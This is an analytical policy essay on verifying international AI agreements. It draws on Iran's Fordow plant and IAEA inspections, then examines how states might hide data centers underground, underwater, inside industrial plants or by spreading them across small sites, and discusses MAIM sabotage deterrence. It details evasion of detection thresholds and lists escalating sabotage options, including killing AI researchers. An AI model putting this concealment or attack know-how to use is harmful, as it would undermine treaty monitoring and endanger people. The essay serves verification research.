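Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in a letter dated 21 September 2009. Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building a secret enrichment plant, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. They had evidently known about it for some time, because member states had already given the IAEA detailed information on the design.

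Whether the letter was late depends on Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, which set out how a state's safeguards agreement works in practice. The original version required states to submit design information at least 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material, so a state could finish most of a plant before telling the IAEA. In the early 1990s the IAEA changed the rule to require notice as soon as a state decides to build.

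Iran accepted the new version in February 2003 and announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. It said construction of the enrichment plant had begun in the second half of 2007 and that the plant would open in 2011. The table applies both versions to those dates, assuming that uranium would have arrived at the start of 2011.

| Rule | When notice was due | The September 2009 letter |
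|---|---|---|
| 180 days before nuclear material arrives | July 2010 | More than nine months early |
| As soon as the state decides to build | Second half of 2007 at the latest | About 21 to 27 months late |

James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), argued that Iran broke its obligations regardless of when it decided to build Fordow. Iran applied the new rule until March 2007, and the rule still bound it after that because a state cannot change its subsidiary arrangements without the IAEA's agreement.

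The lawyer Dan Joyner questioned whether subsidiary arrangements bind a state at all, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010). This objection is more serious than Iran's claim that it could withdraw by letter, because a duty to give early notice is of little use if a state can drop it just before starting work.

In March 2009, before Fordow became public, the IAEA's legal adviser cautiously told the board that Iran's refusal to apply the new rule was "inconsistent" with its obligations. A US diplomatic cable on WikiLeaks (2009) describes the adviser as making obvious efforts to play down any finding of non-compliance. In November the IAEA said Iran's silence about Fordow was also "inconsistent" with its obligations, even if Iran's dates were correct. Iran maintained that it had written to the agency out of a desire to cooperate.

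Late notice also gave the agency less time to plan its inspections. The agency said the disclosure reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants. Iran replied that it had none under construction or in operation, but inspectors could not confirm this by visiting Fordow.

### Protection against attack or a weapons plant

Iran said it needed a plant that would survive a war. In a letter of 28 October 2009, it told the IAEA that Natanz was among the targets "threatened with military attacks". A government body for "passive defense" had prepared protected sites for various organizations, and Iran's atomic energy agency had asked for one as a "contingency enrichment plant". Israel and the United States did bomb Natanz sixteen years later.

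Western governments pointed to Fordow's secrecy and size. A US official said that Iran had begun the plant "with the intent that it be secret", according to Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009). The plant was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, which the United States said could produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

The argument from size is only partly convincing. FAS's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* estimated, from the performance of the centrifuges at Natanz, that each machine did 0.44 separative work units a year. These units measure the effort of enrichment:

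3,000 × 0.44 = 1,320 units a year

A large power reactor needs at least 100,000 separative work units of enrichment a year, so Fordow could have supplied little more than 1 percent of its fuel. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, which Fordow would have needed almost four years to produce.

Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) put the time at two years and calculated that Iran would have to quadruple its production rate to match the United States' projection. Iran could also have started with uranium from Natanz already enriched to nearly 5 percent. About two-thirds of the work would then have been done, and Fordow would have needed a little over a year per bomb. But inspectors were weighing the uranium at Natanz and would probably have noticed the loss.

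FAS concluded that Fordow was the wrong size for either a commercial or a military program and might be one of several plants that Iran planned. A backup plant could be small for innocent reasons, but one that supplied about 1 percent of a reactor's fuel would have done little to sustain a civilian program.

Satellite images raised further doubts because they showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, before the date Iran gave for the start of the enrichment plant. Earlier tunneling was consistent with Iran's account, however, because Iran said the site was already prepared when its atomic energy agency took it over.

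A photograph in Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 is harder to reconcile with that account. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), says the photograph shows support facilities for an enrichment plant that was part of a weapons program in the early 2000s. FDD favors a hard line on Iran, and the documents came from Iran's main enemy, but the photograph is more direct evidence of the plant's purpose than the number of centrifuges.

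Both readings could be true, because a state that wanted to make bombs would also want to protect the plant from air strikes. Rock protects a declared plant as well as a secret one, but Iran might have kept Fordow secret because it feared an attack before the plant was finished. A state building a buried data center could use the same argument to delay declaring it.

### What inspectors could see inside Fordow

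Inspectors first entered Fordow on 26 and 27 October 2009, about a month after the disclosure. The IAEA said that Iran gave them access to all areas. They examined every room, photographed the piping, took samples and confirmed that the plant matched the plans Iran had submitted. The plant had mounting pads and pipes for sixteen cascades, but no centrifuges yet. Outside the process area, the inspectors noted a utilities building with transformers and water chillers, equipment that a buried data center also needs.

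International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors could not confirm why Iran had built Fordow. The agency asked to meet the project manager and designers and to see the original drawings, because inspectors could not tell from a completed room when or why someone had decided to build it.

Over the next fifteen years, inspectors followed large changes in what the plant produced.

| Date | Enrichment at Fordow |
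|---|---|
| October 2009 | None; declared for up to 5 percent |
| January 2012 | Up to 20 percent |
| January 2016 | None, under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| November 2019 | Resumed, up to 5 percent |
| January 2021 | Up to 20 percent |
| November 2022 | Up to 60 percent |
| June 2025 | 5, 20 and 60 percent |

Inspectors were able to check Fordow in detail even though it lies deep inside a mountain. During an unannounced visit in January 2023, they found that Iran had connected two centrifuge cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Samples then revealed uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade. The inspectors could not establish from the particles alone whether this was intentional. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later said that the information it had received was not inconsistent with this explanation.

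Access to the plant also did not let inspectors account for all of Iran's equipment. Under the 2015 deal, they had monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran ended this access in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the remaining monitoring equipment installed under the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuge production and stocks and will not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still visit Fordow, but they could no longer rule out that Iran was sending new centrifuges to a plant they had never seen.

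### The June 2025 strikes

Inspectors last visited Fordow on 10 June 2025. Two days later the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the new plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

The United States joined on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. At Fordow it dropped twelve penetrating bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each. Even a deeply buried plant needs openings for air, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews had aimed the bombs at two ventilation shafts. The Iranians had tried to cap the shafts with concrete, so the first bomb on each was meant to remove the cap and let the next ones go down the shaft.

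At Natanz, the IAEA could tell from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant. At Fordow, it could say only that it expected "very significant damage". Burial shielded the plant and also hid the result of the attack from the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that, according to Iranian officials, the country stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, but no inspector has confirmed this.

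Iran's enriched uranium is a more urgent problem than the buildings. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The Arms Control Association thinks this stock probably survived the strikes.

On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that the country would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran must declare any move of nuclear material out of an inspected plant. Moving uranium away from a site under attack is a reasonable way to protect it, but it also hides the uranium from inspectors if the owner does not report the new location.

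Western governments knew Fordow's design before the first inspection, so the strikes revealed no secrets about it. But Iran's experience may discourage other states from declaring buried sites, since fifteen years of inspections did not prevent an attack. Grossi maintains that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. How far the law of armed conflict protects a declared data center is a separate question.

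### Eighteen months without access

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons in late June 2025. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides met in Cairo that September and agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that continued threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month.

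In June, inspector visits were a key part of an interim deal between the United States and Iran, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). Officials immediately disagreed about what this meant. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Grossi said the deal gave his inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them.

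IAEA inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites in late November. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit.

Iran declared an enrichment plant the day before the war. The IAEA lists it among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities but does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without a precise location or a visit, the agency has learned little more from the declaration than that the plant exists, or that Iran intended to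 build it.

In the meantime the agency has relied on commercial satellite images. It regularly saw vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports that the agency also saw activity at Fordow and Natanz but said it could not determine the purpose without access. ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that there was little movement at Fordow by July.

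Construction has instead picked up at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz that inspectors have never visited. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work there in 2026 than in any earlier year. In late November, satellite images showed rapid work at an underground complex, but its purpose could not be determined from them, according to i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026). Satellite images still reveal tunnels in Iran, but inspectors would have to visit them to establish what is inside.

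### The visit to Kumchang-ri

In 1999 the United States negotiated a visit, outside the normal inspection system, to a tunnel at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. American intelligence had noticed a very large excavation there, northwest of the country's main nuclear center. Officials suspected that it would house a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, in breach of a 1994 agreement to freeze that work.

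North Korea denied this and at one point asked for $300 million in return for a visit. In March 1999, about seven months after the suspicions became public, it agreed to admit an American team. The United States refused to pay for access, although it announced food aid around the same time.

The team visited in May and found an extensive, empty tunnel complex. The State Department said in June that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, finished or under construction. It added that the tunnels were poorly suited to either use in their current form, but that North Korea could adapt them with substantial work. A second visit in May 2000 found no significant change.

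The tunnels' dimensions were useful evidence because a reactor needs a large, specially shaped space. They made it less likely that North Korea had removed a reactor project before the visitors arrived. By contrast, 100,000 chips fill only about 1,400 racks, which an operator could truck away during several months of talks. Removing all trace of the power and cooling equipment for a 200 MW hall would be harder.

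The visits resolved the suspicion about only one site in North Korea. In 2010, the country showed American visitors a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon that outsiders had not known about.

### What carries over to data centers

Inspectors could apply much of their experience at Fordow to a buried data center. They could compare the halls with declared plans, check for extra rooms and count the racks, although these checks would need more detailed rules for AI. A mine with only a few entrances might even be easier to monitor, because inspectors would need fewer cameras to record every rack going in or out. They would first have to establish that there were no other entrances, as part of verifying the design.

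The dispute over declaration dates is also relevant to data centers. If one is built as quickly as Colossus 2, where the first cluster was in place within eight months of land clearing, a 180-day rule would still require notice about two months after work began. At Fordow, by Iran's dates, the two rules differed by two and a half to three years. The choice of rule therefore matters most for sites that take years to excavate.

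A rule based on the decision to build would also need to cover existing mines and bunkers, where most underground data centers are. The owner may have dug the tunnel decades earlier for another purpose, much as Iran said it had prepared Fordow before choosing it for enrichment. Negotiators could require notice when the owner decides to install AI chips, and they could put the deadline in the main agreement to avoid an argument like Joyner's.

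Other parts of the nuclear inspection system work only because inspectors can measure uranium. They can tell from a particle on a cloth how far the uranium was enriched, even if the operator has since changed the pipes back. A chip carries no comparable trace of the models it has trained, so data center inspectors would have to rely on compute accounting, which depends on the operator's records.

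If Iran lets inspectors return, they can weigh what is left of the 440.9 kg of uranium and ask where any missing material went. Chips are more like centrifuges, which a state can make, move and install elsewhere. Counting centrifuges doesn't show how much they have produced. The IAEA could keep track of them only while it could monitor the workshops that made them, which supports the case for tracking chips from the factory.

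A sealed electricity meter could preserve some evidence during a break in inspections. From 13 June 2025 to 5 December 2026, 100,000 chips running continuously at 2 kW each would have used about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours. If the meter survived, returning inspectors could tell from the reading that the hall had been busy, but not whether the chips had been answering users' questions or training a forbidden model.

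## Finding data centers that are buried, scattered or disguised

Satellite analysts found new tunnels in Iran but could not tell what was inside them. Monitors of an AI agreement would face the same problem with a buried data center. Chips in an ordinary factory could be even harder to find, because nothing about the building would attract attention. Some signs of a hidden data center appear only during construction, and others only once the chips are running.

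### Signs of construction

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, UAE, through ordinary daylight images. Free 10-meter-resolution images showed disturbed ground on 14 October 2024, a day before the owner, Khazna, announced the project. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but sharper images showed that the foundations were unfinished at the start of that month and that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

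Pictures taken before the roof goes on are especially useful because analysts may be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of racks the hall will hold. But at Ajman the analyst already knew where to look. An image from May 2024 showed two fenced yards and some storage units on the site, which could have been the start of many kinds of project. The Federation of American Scientists considers daylight images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI uses news reports as well as images to find its candidates, but a state building in secret would not announce its projects.

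Digging a new underground hall leaves a large pile of rock. At the Lefdal mine's ratio of floor space to power, a 150 MW site needs 90,000 square meters. AI racks can be denser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a 10 MW surface site in about 2,000 square meters, which implies 30,000 for 150 MW. If the halls are 10 meters high and broken rock takes up 50% more space than solid rock, the builder has to remove 450,000 to 1.35 million cubic meters. That is 30,000 to 90,000 loads for a truck that carries 15 cubic meters, or 40 to 120 loads a day for two years.

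Satellites can easily see a new rock pile of that size, but at a working mine it would look like ordinary mining waste. A data center built in an abandoned mine with large enough caverns would produce no new pile. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, help establish when activity took place but do not solve either problem.

Sensors on the ground can detect the digging or the cavity. Scher and Thiergart's survey of detection methods includes the geophysical techniques that governments already use to look for underground construction. For example, seismometers pick up blasting, and gravimeters measure the slightly weaker gravity above a cavity.

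Excavating 900,000 cubic meters of rock removes about 2.4 million tonnes. This would reduce gravity on the surface 300 meters above the halls by roughly 150 billionths of its normal strength, which a portable gravimeter can measure. The effect would be more than two million times weaker at a satellite 500 km up, so gravity surveys are mainly useful to inspectors who already have permission to walk over the mountain. Scher and Thiergart note that geophysical methods may also fail to distinguish a data center from any other underground construction.

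### Signs of operation

The main signs of a working data center are its electricity supply and its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. Their figures assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent and an owner who does not try to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | High |
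| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-meter container | Close to none |

The cooling equipment of a 10 MW data center looks too big for the building. About 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual.

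The 10 MW limit is uncertain. It comes from a test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which identified every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the test shows little about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies with better images may also find smaller sites.

Thermal satellites measure heat directly. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that the company's images have a resolution of 3.5 meters and can show when a data center starts operating. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible for large sites. A 150 MW air-cooled data center in a mine would need about 2,500 square meters of openings. These would fill about 200 of SatVu's pixels, but only a quarter of one pixel from Landsat-8, a public satellite with a thermal resolution of 100 meters.

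A warm patch of that size on a bare mountainside would be hard to explain. The owner could avoid this by releasing the heat into deep water or putting the exhaust next to a power station. A coal plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity already gives off roughly 1,500 MW of heat, so the data center would increase that by only a tenth.

Monitors can also look for the electricity supply. The Federation of American Scientists compared the size of a new substation at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis with that of another nearby, and estimated the new one's capacity at 150 MW. The local utility's plans supported the estimate. But a state could power a large site without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each generating tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and a state with similar technology could use it for a data center.

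These signs don't show what the chips are doing or distinguish AI chips from other computers. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity in 2024 was used for purposes other than AI.

### A training run on the seabed

A state might try to avoid detection by putting its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model there with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

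An underwater data center houses its servers in sealed steel capsules on the seabed. Cables from the shore carry power and data, and seawater cools the servers. Microsoft ran a capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 that held 864 servers and drew only 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

The chips alone in the study's example would draw about 70 MW. Servers and network equipment would raise the total to 150 MW, and denser hardware could bring it to 200 MW. At 2 MW per pod, the operator would need 75 to 100 pods, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

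Power and cooling are feasible for a data center in sealed undersea pods, and existing undersea cables already carry far more electricity than it would need. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians on land fix many such faults by hand, such as by cleaning or reseating a network connector, but nobody can do this inside a sealed pod. The operator would have to install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays.

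#### Whether the heat would show

Teague and colleagues calculated how fast the current would have to be to carry the heat away unnoticed. They assumed that the sea surface could warm by at most 0.3°C before the change stood out from natural variation. They also chose conditions that make hiding difficult: 200 MW of heat, a cluster only 100 meters wide, and summer water that mixes to a depth of just 10 meters.

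1. The cluster releases 200 million joules of heat per second.
2. Warming a cubic meter of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules, so warming it by 0.3°C takes 1.2 million.
3. The heat therefore has to spread through 200 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 167 cubic meters of new water every second.
4. The water flows through a cross-section of 100 × 10 = 1,000 square meters.
5. The current must be at least 167 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.17 meters per second.

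This speed is about a sixth of a slow walking pace, and coastal currents are usually much faster. More efficient chips would make hiding even easier. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 85 MW, and a current of 0.07 meters per second would be enough to hide them.

Waste heat is easier to detect in calm water. In a lake where the wind moves the water at 0.005 meters per second, 150 MW of heat from a cluster 300 meters wide would warm the surface by about 0.7°C if it mixed through all 35 meters of depth. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, the surface would warm by 2.4°C. A state hiding a data center underwater would therefore have to avoid lakes and sheltered inlets, even though they are the easiest places to build and guard one.

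Researchers have used satellites to track warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW. But that plant releases its heat at the surface from a single point, while the pods would spread much less heat over a large area of seabed.

#### Whether anyone would hear it

Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the total at 127 to 147 decibels one meter from the source and assume a sensor could detect about 75. The sound could therefore lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way. They approximate the loss in shallow water as:

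loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters)

By the formula, sound loses 52 decibels over about 3 km and 72 decibels over about 60 km. The formula underestimates the loss over long distances in shallow water, so the study uses a working range of roughly 5 to 20 km. A state's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so to monitor a site near the shore, monitors would probably have to place their sensors in those waters, which they could do secretly or with permission under an agreement.

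The hum of an underwater data center would not be enough to identify it, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds. Monitors would probably need to confirm the find by scanning the seabed with a sonar-equipped underwater drone, which a state guarding the site might notice.

#### Ships, shipyards and easier places to hide

Satellites are more useful while the state is installing the pods. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Monitors can follow the ships by their radio transponders and use radar images to look for ships that have switched their transponders off. They can also watch the 20 to 30 shipyards that might be able to build the pods. The method fails if a state laid the cable before the agreement began or disguised the work as an ordinary commercial project,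 although later repair visits might still reveal the site.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is less likely to use the seabed than a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can reach chips in a mine, and the owner can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. An industrial building is even easier to disguise because deliveries and arriving staff attract no attention. They did not calculate how detectable either alternative would be, but their case against the seabed is strong because the difficulty of repairs there would alone deter most states.

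### Chip records, people and visits

Monitors can also look for data centers by tracing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would still be enough for ten training runs of the size in the underwater study. Ownership records do not necessarily show which building a chip is in.

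The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because manufacturers have customer records and very large sites are easy to see. It assumes a cheating state would hide the remaining 1.5 percent and estimates that the state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips.

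Smuggling makes the 98.5 percent figure hard to achieve. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total, so the total is about 2 million. Finding 98.5 percent of them would mean missing no more than about 30,000. Even if monitors located every chip that China had bought legally or made itself, they would have to find about 95 percent of the smuggled ones to reach the group's estimate of 98.5 percent.

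Smuggled chips may still be traceable, though. The investigative nonprofit C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to study how restricted chips reach China. And a buyer who hid chips from American export officials may have had no reason to hide them from neighbors, employees or the power company.

None of these figures is the probability that monitors would discover a covert project, which depends heavily on the people who know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing the project, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is 63 percent, and with 500 it is 99 percent. If strict military secrecy cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the figure for 500 people falls to 39 percent. The true rates are unknown, but a project with a small, loyal staff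 is much safer from informants than one that employs hundreds of contractors.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking money and experts. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to advanced AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, so monitors might notice if several of them disappeared from public work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' records too, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. An unexplained order for large chillers could lead investigators to a site that looked normal from above.

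A visit can then resolve suspicions raised by other evidence, as it did at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors need a reason to choose a particular building. Suppose a country has 50,000 industrial buildings and analysts wrongly flag 1 percent of them as possible data centers. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need 25 years to check the 500 false leads.

### Burial compared with industrial disguise

An AI data center can be buried or on the surface, and its owner may or may not have declared it. The table compares the four cases for a site of about 150 MW.

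| Site | What monitors can learn from outside | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, surface | Location, rough power, new buildings | Exact number of chips and their use |
| Declared, buried | Location, some power and cooling equipment | Also whether the owner has added halls |
| Undeclared, buried | New rock piles, power lines, warm exhaust | Purpose of the tunnel; an old mine may raise no suspicion |
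| Undeclared, surface | An ordinary-looking building with heavy power use | Whether there is any reason to suspect it |

At a declared site, burial adds little uncertainty while inspectors are present, but more between their visits. Satellites can see a new surface building, but Lefdal's operator could fill another level of the mine without changing the site's outline, and much of the extra power and cooling equipment would also be hidden.

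Digging a new tunnel for an undeclared data center reveals that a state is building something underground, even if nobody knows what. A state can avoid most of the evidence that digging leaves by reusing an old mine, but it still has to bring in electricity and remove heat, so mines near existing power plants, smelters or deep water deserve the closest attention.

A data center disguised as part of an industrial plant can be harder to detect than a buried one because the plant also accounts for its power supply. An aluminum smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year uses about 400 MW, at 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. If its owner shut down part of the plant and used the 150 MW this freed to run chips, the smelter would need no new power line, and its total electricity use would not change.

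The owner would have to install extra cooling, which high-resolution images might show. Metal production would also fall by about 94,000 tonnes a year. An analyst could notice the gap by comparing the smelter's electricity use with its shipments. But the analyst would first need a reason to examine that smelter, whereas a new tunnel on a remote mountain would attract attention on its own.

A state could also combine burial and disguise by putting its chips in an unused part of a working salt or metal mine, where trucks, ventilation and a high-capacity power line are already normal. Such a site may be the hardest kind of large data center to find from above, and monitors would depend on records and informants to identify it.

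### Dispersal and the count of chips

Splitting the chips among small sites weakens satellite monitoring even if the owner disguises nothing. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. That is below the level at which Clymer's classifier was reliable. They suggest that a state determined to cheat could easily afford the split even if it raised the cost of the run by 30 percent.

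Spreading the chips across more sites makes each one harder to detect, but it also makes the network harder to run. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized training run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model.

MIRI, a research institute that advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, proposed that states register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It then simulated how a cheater might train a model across many small sites, each with a cluster just below that limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the institute therefore added a limit on the chips' total memory. This change would nearly double the cheater's cost and force the cheater to use five times as many sites.

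The cheater would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If 2,000 people took part and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of revealing the project, the chance of a leak within a year would be 86 percent. Inspectors who found one site might also trace its network connections to others. Twenty sites of a few megawatts each are a more serious concern, because many satellite searches would miss sites that small and a trusted staff could run so few.

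Chip accounting still works against such a network, since 100,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they are in one building or 20. But the records have to be accurate enough to reveal a gap of 0.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million chips. The same gap would be 5 percent of China's estimated 2 million H100-equivalents. Monitors could more realistically detect a gap of that size if they had resolved most of the smuggling cases.

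Monitoring will probably depend even more on counting chips as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site, which is near the limit of what satellites can detect, could go from holding 10,000 H100-equivalents today to about 105,000 in five years. That would be enough for the whole run in the underwater study. The state would need new chips to do this, and monitors could track those from the few factories able to make them.

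## The argument that AI data centers should stay exposed to sabotage

To verify an AI agreement, states need to be able to find one another's chips. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they would also need to be able to disable them. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state with sole control of such AI could dominate every other state, and that its rivals would sabotage its AI project before the state could get that far.

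MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, but they also want governments to keep sabotage feasible. A government that took this advice would leave its own AI data centers open to attack as long as its rivals did the same. Russia and the UAE began planning in 2026 to make their AI data centers harder to destroy.

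### Four premises

Most of the debate assumes that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is deciding whether to sabotage an American project, though the logic is the same with the roles reversed. For China's threat to work, four things have to be true:

1. China would see that the United States was making a bid for dominance.
2. China could disable the American project.
3. China would be willing to do so.
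4. American leaders would know all this and hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend these premises against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can find out what the companies are doing. The leading projects also depend on data centers "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground", and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that rivals would be willing to sabotage these projects, because no rival could rely on an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even American allies would have reason to worry, because the developers might lose control of the system.

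The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But a state following MAIM would strike before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, including the bombing of Fordow three months before they wrote.

### The escalation ladder and remote siting

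Sabotage would not have to begin with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe attacks that gives the target several chances to back down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, adds a practical reason for starting low: the attacker may not know whether a mild attack will be enough until it tries one. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists six steps that China might take:

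1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. Sabotage that investigators could not trace to China, such as hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and their power supplies
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across much of the country

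A threat to take the fourth step is easier to believe if doing so would kill few people. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, reports that Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want companies to build AI data centers in rural areas, where rivals could attack them without civilian casualties. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should also keep the sites away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, since an attack that blacked out a city or a base could start a wider war.

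Remote siting fits well with an AI agreement. A large hall on an empty plain is easier to find and watch than the same hall in an industrial district, and inspectors can still visit it. An attack could still harm people, though, because technicians work in these buildings and construction crews can be on site for years while the owner adds more halls. A government would also have to tell its citizens that it had chosen a location partly so that a foreign attack would do less harm.

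Hendrycks and Khoja say that states should avoid hardening AI development "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", but they do not list which measures are drastic. One possible test is whether the measure would stop another major power from sabotaging the site. A net that protects a transformer from a small drone would not stop China's missiles or hackers, so it should be acceptable under MAIM. Moving the whole site into a mountain would be much harder to accept.

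### How each kind of protection weakens the threat

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents protection as a form of deterrence. In its chapter on averting attacks on AI projects, Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND groups hardening, concealment and resilience as ways to convince an attacker that a strike would probably fail. MAIM depends instead on the saboteur being able to deter the developer.

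| Premise | Burial | Hardening | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would see the bid | Weakens it by hiding halls and added chips | Little effect, unless covers hide equipment | Weakens it by adding sites to watch |
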